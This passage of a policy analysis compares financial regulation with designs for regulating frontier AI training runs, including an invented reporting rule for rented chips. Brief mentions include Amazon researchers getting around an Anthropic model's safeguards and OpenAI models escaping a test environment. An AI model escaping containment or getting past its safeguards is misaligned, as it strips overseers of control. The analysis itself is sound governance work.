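Speed is the best argument for naming a single developer. Officials went from Jassy's warning to a binding order in about a day. Agencies need months to write a class rule, and they are bad at predicting which dangers will arise. Hoefer adds that a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, so it may not want to wait for proof. He also doubts that agencies have the expertise to judge whether a model adds anything new, and that lack of expertise would push them towards broader criteria that are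 easier to apply.

But a class rule is slow only to write. If the last criterion in the table had already been in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence before 9 June, and officials could have argued with the company about safeguards before Fable had any users. Instead, they argued in June, when the product had, by Anthropic's count, already reached hundreds of millions of people.

Commerce could also have written a narrower rule after the emergency. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features of concern, they could put models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer knows which models are covered. Lutnick instead withdrew the controls in exchange for promises from one company. His first letter had no expiry date, and the four members of Congress had to ask him what would end it.

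## Which features of the financial model carry over to AI?

Financial restrictions rely on dollar payments passing through US banks, on banks already keeping records on their customers, and on Section 311 targets being foreign. AI shares only some of these features. The Commerce Department has already borrowed from Section 311 in its 2024 proposal for cloud providers, and its 2026 chip rule also makes intermediaries check their customers.

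### Gatekeepers: holds in part

Treasury can restrict a foreign bank by giving orders to the American banks that handle its dollar payments. In AI, the closest equivalent to those banks is a company that rents out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that such a company has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. The paper concludes that this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job takes. But the company can't check what data the customer trained on, or which safety tests the customer ran, without access to the customer's code and data. It could therefore enforce a rule about the size of a training run much more easily than a rule about what the model can do.

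Some leading developers have no independent gatekeeper. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it is both the operator and the developer. Heim and colleagues want such a company to count as its own customer, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling the work internal. Even then, the developer would still be reporting on itself, as it does under the EU's compute threshold.

Other developers rent computing power from companies that have invested in them. These investors may still report problems, as Amazon did in June when it warned officials about Anthropic's Fable model despite its stake in the company. However, Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, which a cloud operator would not learn from its billing records.

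A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer, much as a bank can, but published weights have no such gatekeeper. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests making buyers the gatekeepers. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and disclose confidentially how they trained and tested them. Businesses that bought a model or its services would have to check the registration or face penalties, just as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. The government could then halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

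Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would apply a similar rule to cloud companies that host foreign models, including models with published weights. He expects the rule to work better for businesses than for individuals, and thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

Neither proposal would stop someone from running downloaded weights at home. In-house use by developers is also hard to cover, because there may be no buyer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes starting with in-house use, because developers often use their most capable versions internally before releasing them, while most existing rules apply at release.

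### Records: holds in part

US banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions even when FinCEN has made no finding against anyone. AI companies also hold a lot of information, but mostly because they need it for billing or security.

American cloud providers have no general duty to verify foreign customers, because Commerce never finished the rule that would have imposed one. Data centres abroad now have a stronger reason to keep records, because the November chip rule requires their suppliers to ask them how they screen customers.

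Companies that sell access to models clearly keep detailed logs, since Anthropic could count the exchanges in individual distillation campaigns. But Anthropic generally asks for identity documents only when something looks wrong, whereas a bank must establish who a customer is before opening an account.

Congress is considering more disclosure, though not always the most useful kind. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two bills that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. One would make data centres that draw at least 25 megawatts report their water and electricity use, but the law firm's summary mentions no duty to report who rents the chips.

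The other bill, the Secure AI Act, would create a public registry of frontier models and require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each model at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused could be fined $100,000 or more a day. Officials would learn more from access to the model than they could from customer records. But the agency could not block a release, and the duty would not apply to a model that never went on the market. Congress is unlikely to pass either bill before it adjourns.

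### The foreign link: fails for the leading developers

A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia is in much the same position as a foreign bank with an account in New York. Both depend on a product or service that the US government can control, and both have few rights in American courts. But the most capable models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Treasury could not make a Section 311 finding against an American company. When Commerce restricted Anthropic in June, it based the restriction on the company's foreign customers, but Americans lost access too.

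Domestic bank supervision is a better model for regulating American developers. Congress sets a threshold, and a regulator supervises the firms above it. This requires a statute, and the firms can make constitutional arguments that a foreign bank usually can't. But the regulator can inspect premises, demand documents and order firms to fix specific problems. FinCEN had none of these powers over FBME Bank and could only make American banks cut it off or restrict its accounts.

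### Number of actors: fails

FinCEN defined mixing by technique partly because it could not list the people who mixed, but a regulator of the largest AI training runs could probably list the companies that carry them out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. Thomas writes that only a handful of models on the market were trained with 10^26 operations or more.

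A class with three or four members is close to a list of names, but it still has some advantages over one. A new company that met the definition would be covered automatically, and every company could read the rule before building anything. Regulators could also supervise each member of such a small class closely, which FinCEN could not do with everyone who mixes cryptocurrency.

The drawback is that a few large companies can more easily agree on what they want from the regulator. Thomas proposes an industry body under government supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He would let the supervising agency set the membership threshold, because existing members would want to set it to their own advantage.

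The small number of frontier AI companies also makes it hard to keep a list of them secret. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009) proposed that regulators make a yearly list of firms whose failure would endanger the financial system. It recommended publishing the criteria but not the list, partly because firms might change their behaviour to get on or off it. By contrast, the White House's 2026 framework for frontier models has a classified threshold, but anyone who follows the industry can guess which companies are near it.

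### Movement across the boundary: the problem carries over

Brunnermeier, Goodhart and colleagues (2009) developed an argument from Goodhart's *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). A rule that has any effect stops firms from doing what they would have preferred, which usually lowers their profits. Customers can then get better terms from firms the rule doesn't cover, so money moves there. Regulated firms set up affiliates outside the boundary to win some of it back. In a panic, the money rushes back to the protected firms, and those outside have to sell assets in a hurry, which makes the crisis worse.

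Britain went through this cycle in the early 1970s. Controls on the main banks pushed property lending to "fringe" banks, which collapsed when the property market fell in late 1973. The Bank of England had to organise a rescue of the better ones, and Parliament brought all banks under supervision in 1979. The problem persists. *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in May 2026, argued that the reforms after 2008 made banks safer but moved much of the risk to funds and securities markets.

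In finance, restrictions can push activity to places they don't cover, and the activity rushes back during a panic. The first half of this cycle has already happened in AI. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented the same chips in neighbouring countries. The rush back has no obvious equivalent, because a dangerous model does not depend on depositors who might move their money somewhere safer.

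In another respect, movement matters more for AI than for finance. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a London office development, British regulators were relieved because any losses would fall on other countries' banks. If a government's restrictions push the training of a dangerous model abroad, that government is still at risk, because someone can use the model against it from anywhere.

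How many developers would move depends on how much the rule would burden them. The EU and California rules probably give a leading developer little reason to leave, but a ban on large training runs would give it a strong one.

Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend putting the regulatory boundary where customers can't easily switch from one side to the other. For AI, that favours a rule about large linked clusters of chips, because splitting a training run between separate clusters makes it less efficient. A rule restricting access to American models fits the recommendation less well, because customers can switch to Chinese models that are often nearly as good and sometimes free to download.

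The financial model would let a firm escape regulation by shrinking, because a small hedge fund can fail without hurting anyone else. This carries over poorly to AI, because a developer that shrinks its training run by distilling someone else's model may end up with most of the same abilities.

### Restricting the activity or supervising the firm

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev give a test for choosing between the two approaches. A rule about an activity is better if the activity can cause a crisis even when the firms doing it are sound, and if a regulator can control it without considering the rest of their business. If the danger comes from a combination of activities, the rule has to apply to the firm as a whole. Banking is the standard example, because taking deposits that customers can withdraw at any time is dangerous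 mainly when the bank also lends the money for 25 years.

Applied to AI, the test gives different answers for different dangers:

- **Renting a large cluster to a restricted company** is a case for an activity rule. The harm doesn't depend on how well the data centre is run.
- **Publishing the weights of a dangerous model** is also a case for an activity rule, because nobody can undo it, however careful the developer is otherwise.
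- **Guarding weights and vetting staff** involve the whole firm, as does deciding which models may work together, so these call for supervision of the developer.
- **Training a large model** falls in between. A regulator can identify the run on its own, but the danger depends on the developer's security and on what it does with the model afterwards.

In the last case, a training run is more useful as a way to identify which developers to supervise than as something to forbid. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention this possibility, in which a statute could use a model's characteristics to decide which companies it covers and then regulate their risky activities in general.

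The test was designed for financial stability, where the event to prevent is usually a firm's failure. An AI developer could cause a disaster while remaining profitable, so for AI "failure" has to mean the failure of a developer's safeguards. AI regulation also has no obvious substitute for capital, the main tool of bank regulation. Capital absorbs a bank's losses regardless of their cause, and safety testing can't do the same for the damage from a stolen model.

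Mehta tries to build a substitute, "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.1, would score 5 × 10^24. Models with higher scores would need stronger safeguards, such as independent audits or isolation from networks.

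Because the formula multiplies its factors, a powerful model confined to a test environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach factor for highly capable models. The escape of OpenAI's models from such an environment in July is a good argument for that minimum. Mehta compares the score to the risk estimates banks use to set their capital, which are also imprecise. But banks can check their estimates against a long history of bad loans, and there is no comparable history of AI disasters.

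Borio, Claessens and Tarashev also argue that activity rules need not treat every firm alike. If a few firms carry out most of an activity, disruption at those firms does more damage, so stricter requirements for them make sense. They recommend using both types of rule together where possible.

### A rule for large training runs on rented chips

The financial cases suggest seven features for a class-based restriction. The table applies them to an invented rule for training runs on rented chips. The rule measures rentals in H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100 or the equivalent on another chip.

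| Feature | What the invented rule would provide | The problem it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting before prohibition | Operators report any customer group that books more than 5 million H100-hours in a year, before the work starts | Officials who restrict a class before they know who is in it |
| Functional definition with exclusions | The rule covers training but excludes running finished models, if the operator's records show the difference | FinCEN's definition of mixing, which covered ordinary habits |
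| Updating power | Commerce can change the figure each year after public comment | Fixed thresholds that cover more ordinary firms as costs fall |
| Successor clause | Anyone who continues training from a saved copy inherits the hours already used | Huione's new names, and runs split between companies |
| Named backstop | Commerce can order a named customer's operators to report smaller rentals, if it gives reasons | Customers who stay just under the line |
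| Appeal | An independent panel rules within ten days, and a court can review its decision | The June letter to Anthropic, which offered no such route |
| Expiry | Orders lapse after 120 days and the rule after three years, unless Commerce renews them | Restrictions that last "until further notice" |

Suppose a developer books 26,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 56 million H100-hours, enough for a run of about 10^26 operations. The operator knows this from the booking, so before the run begins it can report the customer, its ultimate owner, the number of chips and the dates. At this point nothing stops the developer from training.

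If the developer splits the booking between five operators, each provides 5,200 chips, or about 11 million H100-hours. All five must report, and Commerce can add up the reports, which closes a gap in the November chip rule. A developer would need at least 12 operators to avoid the hypothetical rule this way.

Counting booked hours also avoids some arguments about what belongs in a training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if they were allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions. Booked hours count no matter how the developer used them, but that includes idle time and failed experiments, so the rule overstates the size of the final run.

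Brunnermeier and colleagues prefer escalating responses over a single trigger. For rented AI chips, Commerce could begin with questions and then require an inspection or better security. It could suspend the rental if the customer refused to identify its owners or broke those conditions. Suspension needs a fast appeal because 26,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost about $1.2 million a day, so a developer that won after ten days would have lost about $12 million.

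The usual appeals process is much slower. Under Thomas's proposal, a developer would appeal to the industry body's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. A 90-day run would probably be over before the appeals were. Commerce could instead let the run continue during the appeal if the developer kept the weights secure and did not release the model.

The power to update the threshold also needs some limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a good threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Both change quickly in AI, so regulators need to be able to update the threshold. But officials can use that power to reverse policy whenever the government changes. The council that names systemically important financial firms rewrote its guidance in 2019 and 2023, and Mehta notes that a 2026 proposal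 would partly undo the 2023 version. An expiry date makes Commerce justify the rule again, but it also lets an administration that opposes the rule end it by doing nothing.

### Where the design breaks

The rule would miss companies that train on their own chips, including some of the largest developers. It would therefore place a heavier burden on a developer that rents than on a richer one that owns its data centres, and give renters a reason to buy. Commerce could make owners report their own use, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but would then need inspectors to check the figures.

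The exclusion for running finished models would also be hard to enforce. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Heim and colleagues think operators can classify ordinary workloads but say detecting deliberate evasion needs more research. If Commerce dropped the exclusion, a company that rented 600 H100s all year to run a customer-service chatbot would have to be reported, because it would use about 5.3 million H100-hours (600 × 24 × 365).

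A developer that distils another model may need so few computing hours that no operator has to report it. Lowering the reporting threshold enough to cover such developers would also cover thousands of ordinary customers.

Commerce would also have little influence over foreign operators that use Chinese chips, because its power over a data centre in Malaysia, for example, comes from the American chips inside. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Within the United States, Commerce would probably need a new statute, since its 2024 proposal relied on powers aimed at foreign customers.

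Officials might learn little from a reporting rule even if it were perfectly enforced. The few companies that can afford a run of 10^26 operations are well known, and a regulator could ask them about their plans. The reports would be most useful for finding a large run by a company nobody was watching. Reporting alone also might not change what AI companies do, since FinCEN's reporting orders on home purchases did not clearly change what buyers did.

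The design does not work for a model whose weights are already public. Commerce would have had several months to ask questions while the developer was training the model. After publication, suspending the developer's rental would affect only its next model.
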